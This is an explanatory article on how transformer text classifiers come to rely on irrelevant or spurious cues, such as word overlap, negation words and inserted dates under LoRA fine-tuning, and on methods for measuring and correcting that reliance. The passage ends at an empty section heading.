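# How text classifiers come to depend on irrelevant input, and network changes meant to prevent it

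## What a text classifier reads and what it should ignore

Text classification means assigning a piece of text a label from a fixed set. Spam filters do this, as do systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative or flag abusive comments for a moderator. A standard way to build a classifier is to start with a transformer (a kind of neural network) that has already learned a good deal about language from unlabelled text, then train it further on examples that people have labelled.

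Most passages contain content that has no bearing on their label. A film review may mention the weekday, name an actor or misspell half its words, none of which makes it more positive or negative. *Correction of Transformer-Based Models with Smoothing Pseudo-Projector* (Bulgakov, 2026) calls this "label-irrelevant input content". It often affects the output of trained classifiers anyway.

### From a review to a label

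*Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), uses the short review "entirely predictable and lacks energy" to show how BERT classifies text. BERT is a transformer with about 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a current chatbot has, but researchers who study unwanted cues still use it heavily.

Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special marker token in front. Each token then becomes an embedding, which is the sum of a vector of 768 numbers from a learned table and a second vector that encodes the token's position.

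These vectors pass through twelve blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe this as a residual stream, in which each token has one running vector that every component reads from and adds its output to.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "lacks", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the review, divides each result by the square root of the key's dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. If the key of "energy" matches the query well, most of what the head adds to "lacks" comes from "energy". BERT runs twelve such heads in every block. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately,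 using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors to keep their values in a workable range.

The last block outputs one vector per token, but the classifier needs a single vector for the whole review. BERT uses the marker's vector, while other models average the vectors of all the tokens. This step is called pooling. Every vector between input and output is a hidden representation, but the one that matters most in what follows is the pooled vector, h. A final linear layer multiplies h by a weight matrix to get one score, or logit, per label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. That layer is called the classification head, which is unrelated to the attention heads, and everything before it is the encoder.

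Training usually measures error with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, the loss on this review is 0.11; if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Full fine-tuning changes both the encoder and the head. Training with a frozen encoder changes only the head, which for two labels means 1,536 weights instead of 100 million. The head can then only reweigh what h already contains.

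If the reviewer had added "seen on a Tuesday", nothing in the pipeline would mark those tokens as irrelevant. Attention connects every token to the marker, so information from "Tuesday" can reach h just as information from "predictable" does. Whether it changes the label depends on the trained weights.

### Noise, shortcuts and class imbalance

The word "Tuesday" in a film review could harm a classifier in different ways. If reviewers mention weekdays at random, the word is noise, meaning irrelevant content with no statistical relation to the label in training or in use. If a website that publishes mostly negative reviews posts them on Tuesdays, the word is a shortcut, or spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the film. Class imbalance is a separate problem, in which some labels are much more common than others. When nine in ten reviews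 are negative, a network can reach a low average loss by favouring "negative" whatever the text contains, and the few positive reviews offer little evidence about which words matter.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing which solver to run on a problem, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information during use. The paper formally defines shortcut learning as the predictor's reliance on the spurious part.

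Whether a classifier uses a correlation in its training data needs separate evidence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent, but this odds ratio doesn't show whether a network trained on MultiNLI uses the word.

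The researchers use counterfactual edits to test whether a classifier relies on a cue, meaning that its prediction changes when only the cue does. One language model rewrites an input minimally to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and a second model checks the rewrite. The researchers then measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, has an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither BERT nor its relative RoBERTa relied on it. A rewrite can't hold everything else in the sentence fixed, and it removes cues that occur together all at once, so the measured shift is an upper bound on what any one cue contributes. Still, 94 of the 100 edits they audited kept the correct label, and a bound from an intervention is much better evidence of reliance than a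 correlation.

### Why ordinary training takes up any predictive cue

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means looking for the network f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over n training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The formula has no term for whether a cue is related to the meaning of the label, so gradient descent gives weight to any cue that lowers the average.

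In one example, half the training reviews are positive and half are negative. A word agrees with the label when it appears in a negative review or is missing from a positive one. "Dull" agrees with the label 80% of the time, and "Tuesday" agrees 95% of the time because of that website. The two words are independent given the label, meaning that within each class, reviews with "Tuesday" contain "dull" as often as reviews without it.

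*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the logit in a two-label classifier is a log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The weight that minimises the loss is ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for "dull" and ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for "Tuesday". Each counts towards "negative" if the word is present and towards "positive" if it is absent. When the two agree, the score for that label is 4.33 and the classifier is 98.7% confident. When they disagree, the classifier always follows "Tuesday", with a score of about 1.56 and 82.6% confidence.

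So the classifier is right as often as "Tuesday" agrees with the label. Its accuracy is 95% in training, 50% if the website changes its schedule and the word becomes random, and 5% if the association reverses. A classifier that used only "dull" would score 80% in all three cases.

Training worked correctly. The average loss is 0.50 when the classifier uses only "dull", 0.20 when it uses only "Tuesday" and 0.16 when it uses both, so using both is the best solution on the data. When it uses both, "dull" changes its confidence but never its decisions.

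A classifier can depend on a spurious feature even when the relevant feature is the better predictor. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained a linear classifier on synthetic data in which a core feature alone could separate the classes with an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹, while a spurious feature had a correlation of only 0.8 with the label. They also added 1,200 columns of pure noise. The spurious feature had a larger scale than the core one, which made it faster to learn. With ordinary training, the classifier used the spurious feature for the majority of examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise values. It could do this because, with more columns than examples, some combination of random numbers will fit any labels. The spurious feature adds almost nothing to what the core feature carries, so it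 would hardly count as spurious under the formal definition above, but the classifier still relied on it. When the researchers cut the majority groups down to the size of the minority ones, the same kind of classifier relied on the core feature.

Classifiers come to depend on irrelevant input partly because they can learn it faster than the real rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for one simple network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They consider a two-layer network trained on examples whose label depends on whether two input coordinates differ. Neither coordinate predicts the label alone, but a third coordinate agrees with it in most examples. They prove that the network learns the third coordinate first, exponentially fast, and that this then suppresses learning of the real rule. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends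 to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where it doesn't. The proof assumes that the share of disagreeing examples tends to 0. LaBonte and Muthukumar also report preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) suggests that more training reduces a linear classifier's reliance on a spurious feature very slowly. It analyzes data on which gradient descent eventually reaches a solution that ignores the spurious feature, and finds that the weight on that feature, relative to the useful one, can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t after t steps. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the relative weight.

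### Scores that hide the problem, and one that doesn't

Testing the "Tuesday" classifier on held-out reviews from the same source would not reveal its flaw, because it would score 95% there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with images. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout but no better than chance when the shapes' positions changed.

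The standard scores are calculated from four counts. For toxic comments, true positives (TP) are toxic comments that the classifier flags, false positives (FP) are harmless ones that it flags, false negatives (FN) are toxic ones that it misses, and true negatives (TN) are harmless ones that it leaves alone. Accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). Precision (P) is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Recall (R) is TP / (TP + FN), the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). If 113 of 1,000 comments are toxic and a classifier flags 100, of which 80 are toxic, its accuracy is 94.7%, its precision 80%, its recall 71% and its F1 75%. Recall and F1 show a weakness on the rarer class that accuracy hides, but none of the four scores shows whether the errors are concentrated in comments where a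 shortcut suggests the wrong label.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal that a classifier depends on an irrelevant cue. It is the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples, where each group combines a label with the presence or absence of the cue. In the "Tuesday" example, average accuracy is 95%, but worst-group accuracy is zero because the classifier mislabels every positive review that contains "Tuesday" and every negative review that doesn't.

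Two text benchmarks come with such groups. CivilComments contains online comments, toxic or not, and its cue is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion). In MultiNLI the cue is whether "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" appears in the second sentence. Idrissi and colleagues give these counts for the training data:

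| Benchmark | Label | Cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

In MultiNLI the three labels are equally common overall, but 76% of the examples with a negation word are contradictions. In CivilComments 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

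The four CivilComments groups above are the coarse version. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a finer version that pairs each of the eight identities with each label. This gives 16 groups, which can overlap because one comment may mention several identities. Published worst-group figures depend on which version the researchers chose. On the 16 groups, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT after ordinary training had 92.59% accuracy on average and 58.97% in the worst group.

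A classifier can score low on a group because it relies on the cue, but there can be other causes, since some groups may just be harder. The smallest group also doesn't always have the lowest score. In MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment with negation, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

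MultiNLI also shows that "irrelevant" must be defined carefully. One of its contradictions, which Jurafsky and Martin quote, pairs "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with "Tourist Information offices are never of any help". The word "never" matters there. But if the first sentence said instead that the offices are useless, the second would follow from it. The presence of "never" should therefore not affect the label independently of the first sentence.

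### Projection

Several proposed corrections work on the hidden representation h, and most of them use projection. In two dimensions, h can be drawn as an arrow from the origin and projected onto any line through the origin. The projection is the arrow from the origin to the point where a perpendicular from the tip of h meets the line. Subtracting the projection from h leaves the part of h at right angles to the line.

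If u is a vector of length one along the line, the projection of h onto the line is Ph = (u·h)u, where P = uuᵀ. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2.2, so Ph = (1.76, 1.32). The remainder is (I − P)h = (0.24, −0.32), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Projecting a second time changes nothing, because Ph already lies on the line. In 768 dimensions, a subspace of any smaller dimension can replace the line, and P still keeps the part of h inside it and discards the rest.

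In the film-review example, the horizontal axis carries the evidence from "dull" and the vertical axis the evidence from "Tuesday", with +1 for present and −1 for absent. A negative review that contains "dull" but not "Tuesday" sits at (1, −1). The head's weights are (1.39, 2.94), so the review's score is about −1.56 and the classifier gets the label wrong. Projecting onto the horizontal axis moves the review to (1, 0), which raises its score to 1.39 and corrects the label. After projection, accuracy over all reviews is 80% regardless of where "Tuesday" appears, but accuracy on the training data is 15 points lower than before.

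That worked because someone knew which axis to discard and the two axes were at right angles. If "Tuesday" instead pointed along (0.6, 0.8), removing that direction would turn the "dull" vector (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter, so removing the cue would also remove some of the useful evidence.

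## Word overlap and negation in sentence-pair classification

The task in MultiNLI is called natural language inference (NLI). To get labelled pairs in bulk for SNLI, a collection from 2015, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. The caption became the premise, and each sentence became a hypothesis whose label was already known. MultiNLI was built the same way, with premises from ten kinds of writing.

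Workers who write many such sentences fall into habits. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker wrote that at least three people are on the dock; for the possible one, that the woman is providing for her family; and for the false one, that she is not taking money. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found such habits throughout both collections and called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. Workers tended to generalise for entailments, invent a purpose for neutral sentences and negate something for contradictions. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their worked example used "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailment and "to catch a stick" in the neutral sentence.

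The researchers then trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly without seeing it, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got 53.9%, against 35.4% for guessing. Negation words were strong signs of contradiction, and long hypotheses tended to be neutral. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

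Full NLI networks, which see both sentences, did much better on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. The best of three networks scored 87.6% on those MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the rest. The gap suggests that the networks rely on artifacts but doesn't prove it, since some of the remaining pairs may be harder. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can create new artifacts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that a pair is *not* a contradiction.

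### Testing for word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built from pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will wrongly infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". One that also requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise will wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". One that further requires this run to be a complete grammatical unit will wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

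MultiNLI's training data favors these rules. It has 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that go against it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a network could account for those pairs by associating negation with contradiction and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, half of them entailments. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI's test data, but on HANS it almost always answered "entailment". On pairs where the overlap rules gave the wrong answer, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), which suggests that they weren't following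 the overlap rules.

Earlier work had found that BERT could keep track of subjects and objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, BERT did very well on HANS and its MultiNLI score did not fall. But extra data can create new shortcuts. In one experiment, they left passive sentences that entailed their hypotheses out of the added data, and BERT scored 0% on such sentences, probably because the added data still contained many passives that did not entail their hypotheses.

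RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more pretraining, makes fewer of these errors. Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models on MultiNLI three times. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, BERT's accuracy averaged 9.5% and RoBERTa's 80.5%. RoBERTa still got only 30.2% right on pairs where the misleading cue is an unbroken run of words shared by both sentences, and 40.7% where it is a shared complete grammatical unit.

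Larger language models that classify from a written prompt had related weaknesses. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. It answered every word-overlap trap correctly, but its accuracy on MultiNLI pairs fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers appended an irrelevant true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. Negation probably explains only part of this drop, because accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they added phrases like "and red is red" five times, without any negation.

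### Which correlations are spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader doesn't judge by the word alone. They define a competency problem as one where each label is equally likely given any single feature, so the answer depends entirely on how the features combine.

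Real data will almost never meet this standard, and their model of biased writing shows why. Suppose exactly half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and a writer then discards a fraction r of the negative ones. That leaves 1 − r negative reviews for every positive one, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, and collecting more data in the same way won't bring it back to 50%.

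More data makes the bias easier to detect. The test statistic is z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of examples with the word. A share of 52.6% gives z = 0.5 for 100 examples and z = 5.3 for 10,000, which is significant even after correcting for testing 28,000 words. Gardner and colleagues applied such a test to SNLI and found artifacts among ordinary words. "For" and "to" were most strongly associated with neutral pairs, and "there" with entailment.

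They also checked whether networks used these words. They tested a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that had been trained on SNLI, using inputs with one word in one sentence and nothing in the other. The words most associated with a label raised its predicted probability by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points compared with the least associated words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this is weak evidence of how much the same words matter inside a full sentence.

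*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) objects to calling every correlation between a word and a label spurious. Its example is "the pizza was amazing", supposing that both "pizza" and "amazing" are more common in positive reviews. Another group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" normally doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

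A word can also be relevant without correlating with the label. Suppose positive reviews contain "is great" and "isn't terrible" equally often, and negative ones contain "is terrible" and "isn't great" equally often. No single word predicts the label, but swapping any of them for its opposite reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that correlation alone can't identify the harmful cues, and that people need to know something about the task to decide which changes should leave the label fixed.

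*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) classifies features by whether they are necessary for a label (changing the feature would change the label) and whether they are sufficient (adding the feature would produce the label). The word "Tuesday" is neither. "Not" is often necessary, because removing it can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it is rarely sufficient, because its effect depends on the other words, as with "never" in the pair about tourist offices.

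### Finding cues with executable conditions

To find cues for UNMASK to test, Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o, a language model, batches of 40 training examples without labels and asked for superficial patterns that the task doesn't logically require. GPT-4o described each pattern and wrote a Python condition for it, such as one that is true when the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Because the conditions are code, they give the same answer every time, and the researchers can reuse them to test a correlation, check that an edit has removed a cue and sort training data into groups.

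GPT-4o produced 625 candidate cues for MultiNLI. The researchers merged duplicates and used a second language model, Qwen3-32B, to find faulty code, which left 172. They then used an odds ratio to compare each cue with each label. In Idrissi and colleagues' MultiNLI counts, for example, the odds of contradiction are 3.18 to 1 when the hypothesis contains one of the four negation words and 0.43 to 1 when it doesn't, so the odds ratio is about 7.4.

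UNMASK accepts a cue only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, after correction for the number of tests, on both 70% of a 5,000-example sample and the other 30%. It also drops cues that appear in more than 90% of the examples with a label, and cues whose label is correct less than 35% of the time. The researchers ranked the remaining cues by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

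Before making any edits, they checked whether each network over-predicted the cue's label on examples that contained the cue but had a different correct label. All ten cues passed this check on both networks. The check can't separate the cue's effect from the effects of other features that occur with it, so the edits are needed.

### Removing the cues

GPT-4o also wrote the counterfactual edits. The Python condition checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The paired shift is the change in the network's probability for the cue's label after an edit, so a drop from 0.92 to 0.80 is a shift of −12 points. The network counted as relying on a cue if this probability fell by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gave p < 0.01. The shifts in the table are averages over three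 training runs of BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Shift in points | Edited pairs | Networks that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
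| Any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
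| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Absolute words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The odds ratio was a poor guide to which cues mattered, since the three overlap cues have modest odds ratios but produced the largest shifts. These cues are also very common, with more than two shared words occurring in 88.5% of the sampled entailments.

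The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both networks, but this is weak evidence that they ignore it. Its published precision (0.83) and frequency (1% of contradictions) imply that it appeared in only about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. The edit test used 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava put its statistical power at 0.34, or about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. That figure matches a 5% significance threshold, and at the 1% threshold they used, the power would be closer to 0.15. BERT's average shift on this cue was also larger than on two of the cues that passed.

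A model can also rely on a cue without always following it. The test found that RoBERTa relied on all three overlap cues, yet it correctly answered most of the HANS examples in which word overlap points to the wrong answer. Removing the overlap changed its confidence, but in most of those examples the meaning of the sentences still decided the answer.

### How far the edits can be trusted

One edited pair comes from a travel text about temples in Nepal. The original hypothesis denies that Hindu or Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, "because no one knows this construction style". The rewrite replaces "neither" with "cannot" and "no one knows" with "unknown". It removes four cues but is just as negative as the original, and it passes only because "cannot" is not among the 21 listed negation words. The test measures reliance on particular words, not on negation in general.

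The audit covered 100 edits, five for each cue on MultiNLI and five for each cue on CivilComments. The cue was gone in 98. The correct label stayed the same in 49 of 50 edits on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on MultiNLI. The five MultiNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

An error rate of one in ten matters when the measured shifts are around ten points. If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect classifier might lower its probability for contradiction from 0.9 to 0.1 on those pairs. Its average shift would then be −8 points even though it used no shortcut. Label errors are unlikely to explain BERT's larger shifts for three of the cues, because RoBERTa's scores moved by less than 3 points on the same edited pairs. For the other contradiction cues, changed labels could explain part of the shift.

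Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten cues for each, mostly words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Some cues had too few examples to test. None of the five testable cues on SST-2 or the eight on IMDB passed, and the average shifts were −0.26 and −0.67 points.

Sentiment words express what the label records, so they are not shortcuts. Calling a film "terrible" is a way of reviewing it negatively, whereas sharing three words with a premise doesn't make a hypothesis true. But the zero result doesn't show that BERT makes no use of sentiment words. An edit has to keep the review negative, so "terrible" has to be replaced with another criticism, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so a negative one usually contains plenty of other criticism. The result also comes from one training run of one network.

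The test can show that a network relies on a cue, but whether the network should do so is a judgement about the task, as Eisenstein argued. On CivilComments, both networks relied on all ten cues that UNMASK found, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. The largest shift, −66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative.

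UNMASK can only find cues that a short program can detect in a single input. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this rules out topic, writing style and class imbalance, which is a property of the whole dataset. They also use the verified cues to correct the classifiers, by retraining the final layer, training alongside a deliberately biased model or erasing directions from the hidden representation. No method does best on both tasks.

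### Why a classifier takes up some cues and not others

One reason is that networks learn some cues sooner than others, as LaBonte and Muthukumar proved for their two-layer network. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) looked for this in BERT. They scored each MultiNLI training example by how much it lent itself to a shortcut and split the examples into two equal halves. During the first pass through the data, they trained BERT on one half and then the other. Training on the shortcut half quickly raised validation accuracy, while training on the other, harder half lowered it when that half came second.

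Some of this follows from the design. The validation pairs have the same artifacts as the training pairs, so examples that teach those artifacts are bound to help. The score also includes how closely BERT's use of the words after the first pass matches its use at the end of training, so "shortcut example" partly means "example learned early". The encoder was frozen during the first pass, so only the classification head was learning then, from information that BERT already had.

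A planted cue gives cleaner evidence. Du and colleagues added a rare kind of quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they added the mark to every pair in a difficult test set, the network always answered "entailment", so it scored 100% on the entailments and 0% on everything else. Training it to give less confident answers on shortcut examples raised its accuracy to 30% on contradictions and 18% on neutral pairs.

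The cue a classifier learns to use also depends on whether training changes the encoder. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a frozen encoder's hidden representations. Suppose all the code in a training set has Spanish comments and all the prose is English, so either cue would separate the classes perfectly. Let a be the vector that "code" adds to the average hidden representation and "prose" subtracts, and let b be the corresponding vector for Spanish and English. The two class averages differ in the direction a + b, and a simple probe scores a passage by its dot product with that direction, with positive scores meaning code. Code with English comments lies at a − b, so its score is (a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|². If |a| is 2 and |b| is 3, the score is −5 and the probe classifies the code as prose. When the cues conflict, this probe uses whichever one shifts the hidden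 representation more.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so its initial vectors no longer determine on their own which cue the classifier relies on. Researchers can train classifiers on many such pairs of matched cues and give each cue a strength score that predicts most of the results, but the scores for probes and fine-tuned models agree only loosely. Properties of a whole passage, such as its language, are strong cues for both. A fixed string inserted once is a much stronger cue for a fine-tuned model than for a probe that averages over all the tokens. The string barely changes that average, but fine-tuning can teach attention heads to attend to it.

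## A single inserted token in models fine-tuned with LoRA

Du and colleagues inserted their quotation mark on purpose, but text collected from the web contains similar artifacts, such as leftover HTML tags and date stamps. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) tested how much classifiers come to depend on them after fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method that takes little compute and trains only a small number of new weights.

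### How LoRA works

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing a model's pretrained weights and training a small correction to them. For a frozen matrix W₀ with k rows and d columns, the layer's output for an input x becomes W₀x + BAx, where A has r rows and d columns and B has k rows and r columns. Training changes only A and B. B usually starts at zero, so the correction has no effect at first (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, BA can be added into W₀, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

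The number r is the rank. Ax contains only r numbers, so the correction can respond to only r features of the input and move the output in only r directions. At rank 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the correction is (a·x)b. If a·x is 2 for dates and about 0 for other tokens, every date adds 2b to the output and the rest of the text adds almost nothing. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 weights, while its correction has 1,536 at rank 1 and 98,304 at rank 64.

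Higher rank gives the correction more capacity. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that higher-rank corrections memorised more facts, up to a limit. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) shows that a correction of rank r has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, so it can't fit arbitrary labels on a much larger number of examples. That result is about labels with no pattern, but a rule such as "a date means positive" is the same for every text and needs very little capacity, so a low rank gives no protection against it.

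Comparisons between ranks need some care because changing the rank can also change the scale of the correction. Many users multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used α = 32 and r = 8, which gives a factor of 4. With the same α, the factor would be 32 at rank 1 and 0.5 at rank 64. Trained corrections also use far fewer directions than their rank allows. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that the share in use falls as the rank rises.

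### The experiments

Sekhsaria and colleagues fine-tuned five models, ranging from a Snowflake Arctic model with 22 million parameters to Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. They used LoRA ranks of 1, 16, 32 and 64 on four datasets: IMDB film reviews (two labels), financial news (three), multiple-choice common-sense questions (five) and short biographies labelled by occupation (28).

They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training texts of one class only. Each of these texts got either one item or enough items to equal 5 or 10% of its length. The items went at the beginning, at the end or in random places. The paper calls each item a token, although most tokenizers split a date into several pieces.

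In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a later thesis on the same experiments, Mateos Salles (2026) explains that different texts received different dates, so the models had to respond to dates in general, not to one string. Runs with a single repeated date, or with fifty or a hundred different ones, gave similar results.

### Defining a spurious token by entropy

Sekhsaria and colleagues call a set of tokens spurious for a label if the label's conditional entropy is much lower given any token in the set than given any token outside it. For a token t, this entropy is H(y|t) = −Σ p(y|t) log₂ p(y|t), summed over the labels y. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is when t is present.

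IMDB has 12,500 positive and 12,500 negative training reviews. Suppose that after insertion 6,300 reviews contain a date and 50 of those are negative. Then 99.2% of the reviews with a date are positive, and the entropy of their labels is 0.07 bits. In the earlier film-review example, the entropy is 0.72 bits for reviews containing "dull" and 0.29 bits for those containing "Tuesday". A word that is equally common in both classes leaves the full 1 bit. Dates inserted at random into both classes would also leave about 1 bit, so they would be noise to the classifier.

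The formula measures only how well a token predicts the label. A relevant word such as "terrible" could also have low entropy, so Sekhsaria and colleagues specify that they mean semantically irrelevant tokens. The formula also works badly on the inserted dates. Their example code draws dates from 1900 to 2100, about 73,000 possibilities, so most dates would appear in very few reviews. When they measured entropy on clean datasets, they left out tokens that appeared in fewer than 50 texts, and that cutoff would discard nearly every inserted date. Replacing all dates with one placeholder before scanning a dataset this way would avoid the problem.

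### One date decides the label

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted one date at a random position in every training review of one class and set the LoRA rank to 64. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their true label.

| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
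| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The two models trained with dates followed them in 98.7% and 98.0% of the reviews. Because the test adds dates to both classes, this is good evidence that the models rely on dates, not just that their predictions correlate with them. The training data is an extreme case, since every text in one class has a date and no text in the other does. The rule "date or no date" therefore labels the whole training set correctly, and the model can reach a low loss without using anything else in the review. If only half of the positive reviews have dates, the rule labels 75% of the training set correctly, and if a quarter do, it labels 62.5% correctly.

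### Why rank seems to work in both directions

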